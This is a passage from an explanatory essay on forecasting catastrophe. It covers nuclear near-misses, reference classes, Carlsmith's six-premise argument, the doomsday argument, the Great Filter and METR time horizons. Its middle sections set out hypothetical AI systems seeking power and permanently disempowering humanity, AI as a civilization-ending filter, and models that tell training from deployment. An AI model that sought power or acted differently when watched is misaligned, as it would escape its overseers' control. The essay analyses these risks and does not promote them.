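The anthropic shadow would also do little to explain why no nuclear war has happened since 1945, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If the chance of anyone surviving were 90 percent, then even with P at 0.5, an estimate based on the record would be off by only 6 percent. The 81 years without nuclear war are therefore real evidence, though people disagree about how to interpret them.

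Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) write in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, that people in nuclear-armed states commonly credit deterrence for these decades without nuclear use, believing that leaders held back because they feared massive retaliation. Lewis and colleagues counter this view with a long series of disturbing close calls.

Max Tegmark, a physicist, attributes the absence of a global nuclear war largely to luck. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he lists causes of past scares, including computer malfunctions, power failures and navigation errors, and writes that a global nuclear war might already have happened without Vasilii Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban crisis, vetoed the use of a nuclear torpedo. Petrov judged in 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles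 was false. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, said the Cuban crisis ended without a nuclear explosion because of "plain dumb luck". Nautilus quotes him and adds that after so many near misses, one starts to wonder whether it really is luck.

In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and thinks that most did not bring the world to the brink of nuclear war. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were prudent and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

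Both sides can cite Vasili Arkhipov's refusal to approve a nuclear torpedo launch during the Cuban Missile Crisis. His veto was a safeguard working if navies choose and train officers to stay calm, but it was luck if most officers in his place would have agreed to fire. Because the crisis happened only once, it doesn't show what other officers would have done.

If each of Tertrais's 37 crises had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, the world would have had only a 2 percent chance of getting through all of them. At 2 percent each, it would have had a 47 percent chance. So the average risk per crisis was probably well below 10 percent, but the record is hardly enough to distinguish a negligible risk from one of 2 percent, which would add up if crises keep coming.

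The list of crises is also unreliable. Airlines and other industries have become safer by studying their near misses, but governments have strong incentives to hide nuclear ones, according to a study from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory. Hidden cases would mean that crises are more frequent but also that more of them ended safely, so they might not make the record look worse.

The risk may also change over time. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* argues that accidents have become less likely. A reader replied that early-warning systems may well be more reliable now, but that a Chinese policy of launching on warning would raise the risk by at least half.

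In the autumn of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, published forecasts of nuclear war ranged from 1.6 to 17 percent, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). The lower figure came from the forecasting group Samotsvety and the higher from Tegmark. They defined the event slightly differently, but even if they had used the same definition, the absence of nuclear war that followed would favor the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.2. At that rate, it would take more than a decade without nuclear war to favor it by ten to one.

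### Choosing the comparable cases

Davidson's repair of Laplace's rule needs a reference class, as do most other attempts to find a starting probability for a catastrophe caused by AI. At least three classes seem natural. The counts below are only illustrative, but applying the rule to them shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

One reference class is failed prophecies of doom, which recently came to include von Foerster's date. If 100 such prophecies have been made and all have failed, the rule gives the next one about a 1 percent chance of coming true. The list was bound to contain only failures, because a correct prophecy of extinction would leave nobody to record it. By Thomas's reasoning the list is still some evidence, since a world full of reliable prophets of extinction would probably have ended by now. Its bigger weakness is that it measures how reliable prophets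 are. It is an equally good reason to ignore prophets of doom and of paradise who offer only confidence, but it is much weaker evidence about a new danger that someone has described in detail.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the class of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the internet. None of them has destroyed civilization. With 20 such technologies, the rule gives a chance of 1/22, or about 4.5 percent, that the next one will. That is surprisingly high for the most comforting comparison in the debate, but 20 safe cases are too few to support a much lower estimate unless the forecaster started with one. The class excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which Joy thought were the right comparison, because they are not general-purpose.

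Forecasters who expect catastrophe often compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that our own lineage probably drove some other hominins to extinction. If this counts as one arrival and one disaster, the general form of Laplace's rule, which is (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s events in n trials, gives 2/3. But one case is too few to establish a base rate, and a forecaster could instead count the outcome for each species separately. Neanderthals are extinct, chimpanzees survive in reduced numbers, and rats have thrived alongside humans. Humans also evolved without a designer, whereas companies build AI systems and can test, sell or switch them off.

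A forecaster who is unsure which class is right can take a weighted average of them. If the weights are 60 percent for failed prophecies, 35 percent for general-purpose technologies and 5 percent for the arrival of a new species, the average is about 5.5 percent, and the class with the smallest weight supplies three fifths of it. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether that weight should be 5 percent, 50 percent or zero. No base rate can settle this, because it depends on whether AI systems will behave like tools or like rivals, which is a question about how they work.

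### Multiplying out an argument

A forecaster who distrusts reference classes can instead break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for a catastrophe in which AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humans by 2070. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), has six premises. It covers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

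| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
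| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

Few people can tell whether their confidence in one of these premises is 40 percent or 50, and errors of that size compound when they all run in the same direction. Raising the probability of every premise by 10 percentage points, with the last capped at 100, brings the overall probability to about 13 percent, while lowering each by 10 points brings it to 1.6 percent.

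Long chains of steps can make an event look too unlikely. People hesitate to call any uncertain claim 95 percent likely, and multiplying several cautious estimates gives a very small number. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent. Splitting each step into two and still giving every one 80 percent lowers the total to 7 percent, even though the event is no less likely. People may also forget that the estimate for each later step should assume the earlier ones have happened. If the first premise is true, AI has probably advanced quickly, and this should affect the later estimates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* uses a longer chain to reach the figure in its title, so its conclusion is especially sensitive to how it handles the dependence between steps.

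A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate leaves out catastrophes from AI systems that do not seek power, as well as cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

Breaking a catastrophe into a chain of steps can also make it look too likely. Someone who finds each step of a vivid story plausible may accept the whole story without multiplying the probabilities. The writer may also have missed a step, and including one with a probability of one half would halve the estimate. The result also depends on whether the steps are required for a catastrophe or for a good outcome. Suppose that a good outcome requires developers to notice the danger, have time to address it, find a solution and persuade their competitors to adopt it. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of success is 41 percent and the chance of failure is 59 percent. The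 same person might find both this list and a list of steps to catastrophe reasonable.

Adding up many possible routes to disaster causes a related problem. If forty scenarios are each assigned a 1 percent chance and no two can happen together, the total chance of disaster is 40 percent, even if nobody has good evidence for any of them. Martin and colleagues describe a general result in which probabilities too small to matter individually add up to strong confidence in something false. They propose a measure of possibility that is only as high as the best-supported scenario allows, so adding weaker scenarios doesn't raise it. The drawback is that this measure ignores the number of scenarios, even though a country with forty enemies is in more danger than a country with one.

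Carlsmith tried to guard against such effects by rewriting his six-premise argument with three premises, and again got about 5 percent. He did not think this helped much, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Thorstad's doubts about rapid progress bear mainly on the first premise, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will have many opportunities to intervene bears on the later ones. The chain also shows how much news about AI's capabilities can change the total. Someone who becomes certain of the first two premises, and changes nothing else, gets 9.9 percent. To reach 20 percent or more, that person would need evidence about whether safe systems are hard to build and whether people could stop the unsafe ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes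 such evidence easier to look for by restating the argument as separate claims, such as that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

### Belief and plausibility

Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 percent is more informative than his estimate of 5 percent, but it does not show whether the range is wide because the evidence conflicts or because evidence is lacking. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a way to distinguish the two. "P(doom)" is a common name for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

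Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between belief and plausibility represents the sides you have not seen.

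An expert on AI can likewise divide 100 percent among the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and ignorance. For the die, these shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the share of evidence for, and plausibility is that share plus ignorance. Lohn obtains a single probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides. An expert who says 25 percent might have complete evidence, three quarters of it against a catastrophe, and so consider one fairly implausible. Another expert could reach the same 25 percent with 0.1 percent for, 0.3 percent against and 99.6 percent ignorance, and so be unable to rule a catastrophe out.

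Lohn then combines the views of two hypothetical experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe and ignorant about everything else. Neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their evidence for it accumulates and its plausibility is 100 percent. The chance that neither expert's evidence applies is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, which leaves a combined belief of 32 percent.

Now suppose the experts meant the remaining 85 and 80 percent as evidence that no catastrophe will happen. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percent, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent. They contradict each other in the other 29 percent. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 4 percent. Yager's rule treats the contradictions as ignorance, so belief is 3 percent and plausibility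 is 32 percent.

Two experts who said 15 and 20 percent can therefore support a combined belief of 3, 4 or 32 percent, depending on what they meant and how an analyst handles their disagreement. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that no rule is always best. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is often untrue in a field where everyone reads the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn uses a method closer to averaging. It gives a belief of about 5 percent and a plausibility of 75 percent when the numbers are reduced to reflect experts who are only 30 percent reliable.

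A high plausibility is easy to misread because ignorance raises the plausibility of every outcome that the evidence has not excluded. A forecaster who knows almost nothing would find both a catastrophe and a wonderful transformation nearly 100 percent plausible. A government deciding how much to spend on safety still needs a way to weigh the two, and a single probability provides one, despite its faults. Lohn would still ask experts for that probability, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it.

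## Arguments from humanity's place in time and from a silent sky

Lohn's experts have to judge how AI systems will behave, as Carlsmith does when he assesses his premises. Some physicists and philosophers have tried to forecast humanity's future without judging any particular danger. They start from the number of people who have lived so far, or from astronomers' failure to find any sign of other civilizations.

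### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter came up with the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie, whose estimate of the extinction risk Joy quoted, later developed it at length. The argument is unrelated to von Foerster's doomsday date, which came from extending a growth curve. Bostrom explains the argument in three steps in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*.

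In one thought experiment, a hundred people each sit alone in a cubicle. Ninety cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. If you are one of these people and know nothing else, you should be 90 percent confident that your cubicle is blue. If everyone bets on blue, 90 percent will win, whereas only about half would win by flipping a coin. This argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers.

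Now suppose the cubicles are numbered 1 to 100. Someone flips a fair coin and creates a person in every cubicle if it lands heads, but only in the first ten if it lands tails. You find yourself in cubicle 7. The chance of that was 1 in 10 if the coin landed tails and 1 in 100 if it landed heads, so the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 10:1.

The last step replaces cubicle numbers with birth ranks. About 117 billion humans have lived so far, so that is roughly your position in the order of births. Suppose there are only two possibilities: humanity dies out fairly soon, after a total of 200 billion people, or it spreads through the galaxy and the total reaches 200 trillion. By the self-sampling assumption, the chance of having exactly your rank is one divided by the total, which makes it a thousand times higher if the total is 200 billion. Someone with a 1 percent prior for the smaller total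 starts with odds of 1 to 99 and should end with odds of

1,000 × 1/99 ≈ 10 to 1,

or a probability of about 91 percent.

Any rank below 200 billion gives the same result (Bostrom used 60 billion), but the rank affects how soon the end would come. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, another 83 billion births would take more than 600 years, so even someone who is 91 percent sure of the smaller total need not expect extinction in this century.

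Bostrom writes in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that he has met over a hundred objections, many of which contradict one another. One objection is that a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. He replies that any method based on probability misleads some people. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90 percent of them will be right.

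Another objection is that the two totals are artificial. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver spread the prior evenly over 2,048 possible totals, up to about 2 trillion people, and found a much milder shift, but the expected total still fell by more than 40 percent. The prior also matters a great deal. Someone who began by giving the smaller total a one-in-a-million chance would end by giving it only one in a thousand. The argument therefore doesn't justify fatalism, because anything that makes nuclear war or an engineered plague less likely lowers both the prior probability of the smaller total and the final one.

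### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at a similar idea using time instead of births. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the date of his visit. He therefore had a 50 percent chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If he was, its future would be between one third and three times as long as its past, or between two years and eight months and 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years later. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account of this and of the general rule he drew from it, which is that something will last at least Y more times its present age with a probability of

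1/(1 + Y).

If we observe something at a random point in its lifetime, there is a 95 percent chance that it will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave our species a 95 percent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

This is Sevilla and Erdil's formula again. Applied to years, it puts the risk of extinction in the next century at 0.05 percent. Gott's reasoning applies equally well to births. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and about 13 billion more will be born in the next century at the present rate, so the chance that humanity goes extinct before then is 13/(117 + 13), or 10 percent. The two answers differ by a factor of 200, and the claim that we do not live at a special time gives no reason to prefer years to births.

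Carlton Caves, a physicist, thinks Gott's rule is usually invalid. Before you learn how old something is, you have some idea of how long such things last. Learning its age rules out every shorter duration but does not change the relative probabilities of the longer ones. According to the rule, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday has a 50 percent chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Nobody would believe this, because we know how long people live.

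Caves agrees that if you pick something already under way without learning its age, it is equally likely to be in the first or the second half of its existence, but he thinks Gott is wrong to keep using this rule once the age is known. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's own rule gave him an expected gain of $3,000, but he declined, saying "I don't do bets," and objected that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. Caves (2008) reports in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, that all six dogs had died.

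Caves thinks the rule is legitimate only when you cannot identify any time scale for the thing in question. That is hard to say of humanity, because the extinction rates of other mammals provide one time scale and the pace of dangerous new technology provides another. Both are better evidence than our species' age.

### Extinction or transformation

Carter's argument concerns the end of a series of births, which could come without anyone dying. *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (Hanson, 1998) points out that our descendants may become so different that they are no longer human. The forecast then depends again on whether the reference class of observers includes such descendants.

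Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to extinction after 200 billion humans have lived, 9 percent to a post-human transformation at the same point, followed by 200 trillion posthumans, and 90 percent to ordinary human life continuing until 200 trillion humans have lived. To account for birth rank, they divide each prior by the number of beings in the class and rescale the results to total 100 percent.

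| Outcome | Prior | If only humans count | If posthumans count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| Post-human transformation | 9% | 89% | 1% |
| Ordinary human life continues | 90% | 1% | 8% |

If only humans count, the series stops at 200 billion whether humanity goes extinct or is transformed. A birth rank of 117 billion is equally probable in both cases, so transformation remains nine times as likely as extinction, and the doomsday argument becomes a strong argument that a transformation is coming. If posthumans count, someone with the same priors should be 91 percent sure of extinction.

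Defenders of the argument often say that the class should include all intelligent creatures, which would rule out the happier interpretation. Hanson suspects bias, because people who like to think of themselves as educated tend to draw the line at their own level or higher, and humans may do the same with intelligence. He shows how much the choice matters with a miniature universe of four places and five moments, in which humans may never evolve, die out early, overrun their planet and then die, or become posthuman first. If only humans count, a human living at the third moment should put the chance of an early end at 60 percent. If posthumans count as well, his method gives 68 percent (he prints 72, apparently a slip), and if monkeys also count, it gives 32 percent.

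In a mailing-list reply to Hanson titled *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?* (1998), Bostrom suggested a test for who belongs in the argument's reference class. You can imagine forgetting your birthday and estimating about a 1 in 12 chance that you were born in March, but you can't imagine forgetting everything except that you are a material object, because whatever remained would not be you or be estimating anything. The test excludes rocks but doesn't clearly settle whether posthumans belong. Bostrom suspected that "metamorphosis, not doom" was a viable interpretation, though not clearly the right one. He added that this interpretation was awkward for people who hoped to survive into the posthuman world.

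### The self-indication assumption

The most popular way to avoid the argument is to treat your own existence as evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, you should consider a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies, because you are more likely to exist in a world with more people.

With the same numbers as before, the odds of the smaller total against the larger begin at 1 to 99. The larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so your existence changes the odds to 1 to 99,000. Your low birth rank then multiplies the odds by 1,000 in favor of the smaller total, bringing them back to 1 to 99. The two effects cancel exactly for any pair of totals, so neither changes the estimate of extinction risk you had formed by studying weapons, diseases and machines.

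Hanson gives an example in which this reasoning seems natural. You wake up hung over in a hotel room and remember only that you are a musician on tour. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but they spend three times as many nights in hotels as the others, so the chance that you have a lasting career is one half. Caves's correction to Gott's rule works the same way. Something that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be under way when you come across it, and Gott leaves this out.

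*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) compares two experiments to show where the disagreement lies. In both, you belong to a large pool of volunteers, and the experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to fill ten numbered rooms or a thousand. In the first, she picks volunteers at random, so being picked makes you 99 percent confident that she filled a thousand rooms. Learning that your room is one of the first ten then lowers that confidence to 50 percent. In the second, she has promised to include you, so being picked leaves the odds even, and learning that your room is one of the first ten makes you 99 percent confident that she filled only ten.

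Olum thinks our situation resembles the random draw. Only a few people can have the promised place, while everyone who exists can use the doomsday argument, and nobody has reason to think that the universe had to include them in particular. He also objects that the doomsday argument would give people absurd powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, and humanity firmly resolves to colonize the galaxy if it explodes and to stay at home if it does not. An explosion would then put us among the earliest of an enormous number of people, so by Carter's reasoning we should conclude that the star will probably not explode. The same reasoning would apply even if the star's fate were already settled and the light had not yet reached us.

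But the self-indication assumption has strange consequences of its own. Bostrom imagines physicists who have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely to be true. If one theory implied infinitely many observers, the assumption would make it certain. Bostrom thinks nobody can settle such questions by reasoning alone, and he rejects the assumption.

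*The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* replies that rejecting the self-indication assumption leads to equally ridiculous certainty in other cases, so Bostrom's example should not count against only one side. This seems right, but it leaves a choice between two uncomfortable principles. We could avoid that choice if we knew that the universe contains many civilizations, some short-lived and some long-lived, in known proportions. Most observers would then belong to the long-lived ones, so your belonging to humanity would suggest that humanity is long-lived. This would cancel the effect of your low birth rank without the self-indication assumption. However, nobody knows of even one such civilization.

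In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) claims to have a version of the argument that works whether or not one accepts the self-indication assumption. It gives a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2 percent a year, or 18 percent over a century. That would be a serious risk, but far below the near certainty that Carter's argument can produce.

### The Great Filter

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and a civilization would not need long to spread among them. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, estimates that self-copying probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years.

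In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) draws a conclusion about humanity's future from the fact that no civilization seems to have expanded across the universe. He lists nine steps from dead matter to such an expansion, including self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, tool-using animals and our own present stage. He argues that at least one of these steps must be extremely improbable, and he calls this obstacle the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, humanity has been very lucky and may have a great future. If the earlier steps were easy, it must lie ahead, so anyone who thinks intelligence evolves easily should be pessimistic about what happens next.

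The speed at which life appeared on Earth is poor evidence about how hard the earlier steps were. Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the last three locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the fifth is a hundred times as hard as the third. Any creature that looks back on its own evolution is one of the successes, so it will find that even a nearly impossible step took a reasonable amount of time. Hanson finds about five roughly equal gaps between the major changes in the fossil record, which is what several very hard steps would produce, though he gives reasons to be careful with this pattern.

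Bostrom therefore hopes that space probes will find no life or fossils on Mars. If life began independently on both Earth and Mars, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, and the origin of life could not be the filter. Life that had traveled between the planets on a meteorite would not show this. Bacteria would be bad news in his view, and the fossil of a more complex animal, such as a small mammal, would be far worse, because it would eliminate nearly all the candidates for a filter in our past. If Mars is sterile, he thinks we may have a good chance of developing into "some kind of posthuman existence". He also warns that a filter behind us would not make us safe, since there may be another one ahead.

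### Two filters that might lie ahead

A filter in our future would have to stop almost every civilization. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that nearly always destroys the civilization that discovers it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would not stop enough civilizations, because some would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse that lasted a thousand years would not be enough either, because that is a very short time for a planet billions of years old.

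In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI is the technology that destroys most civilizations. He argues that a civilization can build superintelligence within decades but may need centuries to settle other planets, so it meets the danger while everyone still lives on one planet. He supports this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to L, the number of years a civilization sends out signals. With optimistic values for the other six factors, the number is about 0.01 × L. If AI ends most civilizations after 100 to 200 years of signaling, the galaxy has only one or two detectable civilizations at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

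The calculation shows that a short L is compatible with silence, but so are many other values. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer much lower figures for the chance that intelligent life evolves. With those figures, the galaxy would be silent even if every civilization lasted a billion years.

The other difficulty is that a machine that killed its makers would still exist. Garrett himself says that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. His proposal works best if AI causes a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines, and this would have to happen almost everywhere. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a similar objection to Garrett's proposal and to a recent suggestion that rational machines would see no point in expanding. Whether expansion is rational depends on a civilization's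 goals, and one that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to send out at least some quiet probes.

John Smart has a much happier explanation for the same silence. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations go through a post-human transformation and disappear from view. They would turn toward "inner space", using ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of matter and computation until they live in something like a black hole. Smart's own summary in Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) adds that civilizations that reach this state may be able to connect with one another instantly and compare what they have learned.

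Smart says astronomers could test his idea, because radio leakage from each civilization should stop once its machines surpass it. But leakage would also stop if the machines killed everyone, so the test would not distinguish his forecast from Garrett's. A better test is his prediction that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the older civilizations would already have left.

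Smart's explanation also allows few exceptions, if any. He describes civilizations that stay in ordinary space as very rare developmental failures. But if there had been a billion civilizations and one in a million failed this way, a thousand would have stayed, and Bostrom and Hanson both argue that a single expanding civilization could fill the galaxy.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

Garrett and Smart both assume that the silence needs an explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that it does not, and that it seems puzzling mainly because people use a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation.

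They demonstrate the mistake with an invented example. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the average is still 100 civilizations, but much of that average comes from a few very crowded galaxies, and the median is only about 9. The galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the whole product tiny.

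Sandberg and colleagues then applied this to the real equation in two ways. They collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random, which gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They also chose their own ranges to represent what scientists know. The widest by far is for the origin of life, where they think the uncertainty covers at least 200 orders of magnitude. With these ranges, the average number of civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

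| Probability of being alone | Before considering the silence | After considering it |
|---|---|---|
| In our galaxy | 52% | 53–99.6% |
| In the observable universe | 38% | 39–85% |

The figures in the last column depend on which observation one uses. Radio searches of nearby stars hardly change the result because they have covered so little of the galaxy. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy produces the high figures, but only if one accepts that civilizations would spread.

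The silence also lowers estimates of some factors much more than others. It is evidence that at least one factor is low, and the factor we know least about is the most likely to be very low. In the model, the median estimate for how often life arises falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by half at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. It is equally weak evidence for Smart's transformation, because there is no need to explain where other civilizations went if they probably never existed. It gives slightly more support to Bostrom's hope, since a rare origin of life would remove one reason to fear the future, though it would not show that superintelligence is safe.

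Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would change if biologists reduced the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, which is why independent life on Mars would still matter. It would also change if we were radically uncertain about the fraction of civilizations that anyone could detect. They put that fraction between 1 and 100 percent, and Smart would say it is practically zero, so their model excludes his idea by assumption. Their model allows for Garrett's civilization lifetime of 100 to 200 years, but gives it only about a 4 percent chance. Someone with other reasons to believe either theory can keep believing it, but the silence adds little support.

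The self-indication assumption undermines this conclusion. Grace (2010) pointed out in *SIA doomsday* that using the assumption to escape Carter's argument creates a new argument for a filter ahead of us. Suppose an early filter would leave one civilization at our stage in every billion galaxies, while a late filter would leave a thousand in every galaxy, nearly all of which would soon fail. There would be a trillion times as many people in our position if the filter were late, so the assumption multiplies the odds of a late filter by a trillion. This would easily outweigh the doubts about the origin of life on which Sandberg and colleagues rely.

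Even if the filter is late, it need not be extinction, since civilizations that moved into black holes, as Smart proposes, would also leave the sky silent. It is also unlikely to be a superintelligence that kills its makers and then colonizes the galaxy, because we would probably have seen signs of one. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that surviving civilizations might run enormous numbers of simulated people whose experiences match ours. The self-indication assumption would then favor a universe in which some civilizations get past the filter, and it would also imply that we are probably simulated.

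## Measurements of AI progress

To judge how soon AI might transform human life or end it, forecasters of all views look at tests of AI systems. The results they cite most often come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

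### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The longer a task takes people, the less often the model tends to succeed, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

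P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and b measures how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half.

The length of the horizon depends a good deal on the choice of 50 percent reliability as the threshold. If b is 1, the model is 80 percent reliable only on tasks up to a quarter as long as h, and 99 percent reliable only on tasks up to one ninety-ninth as long. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would then be 80 percent reliable on tasks of up to about 7 hours and 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which have followed a very similar trend, but it does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

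The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work by itself. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

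### The November 2026 figures

METR built harder tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. If that growth continued, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

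In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the trend so far much better than a hyperbola, the type of curve that von Foerster and Roodman used. METR rejected an S-curve because it saw no slowdown, but early data cannot rule out an S-curve. The same problem arose in the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis.

Estimates of time horizons are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time is more certain. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but at the current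 pace this would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by little more than four months. A more serious possible bias is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks seem shorter than they are and make the trend itself wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

A larger gap is in the kind of work METR can score. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer grades METR's tasks, that the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. METR acknowledges all this, and its November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the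 other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

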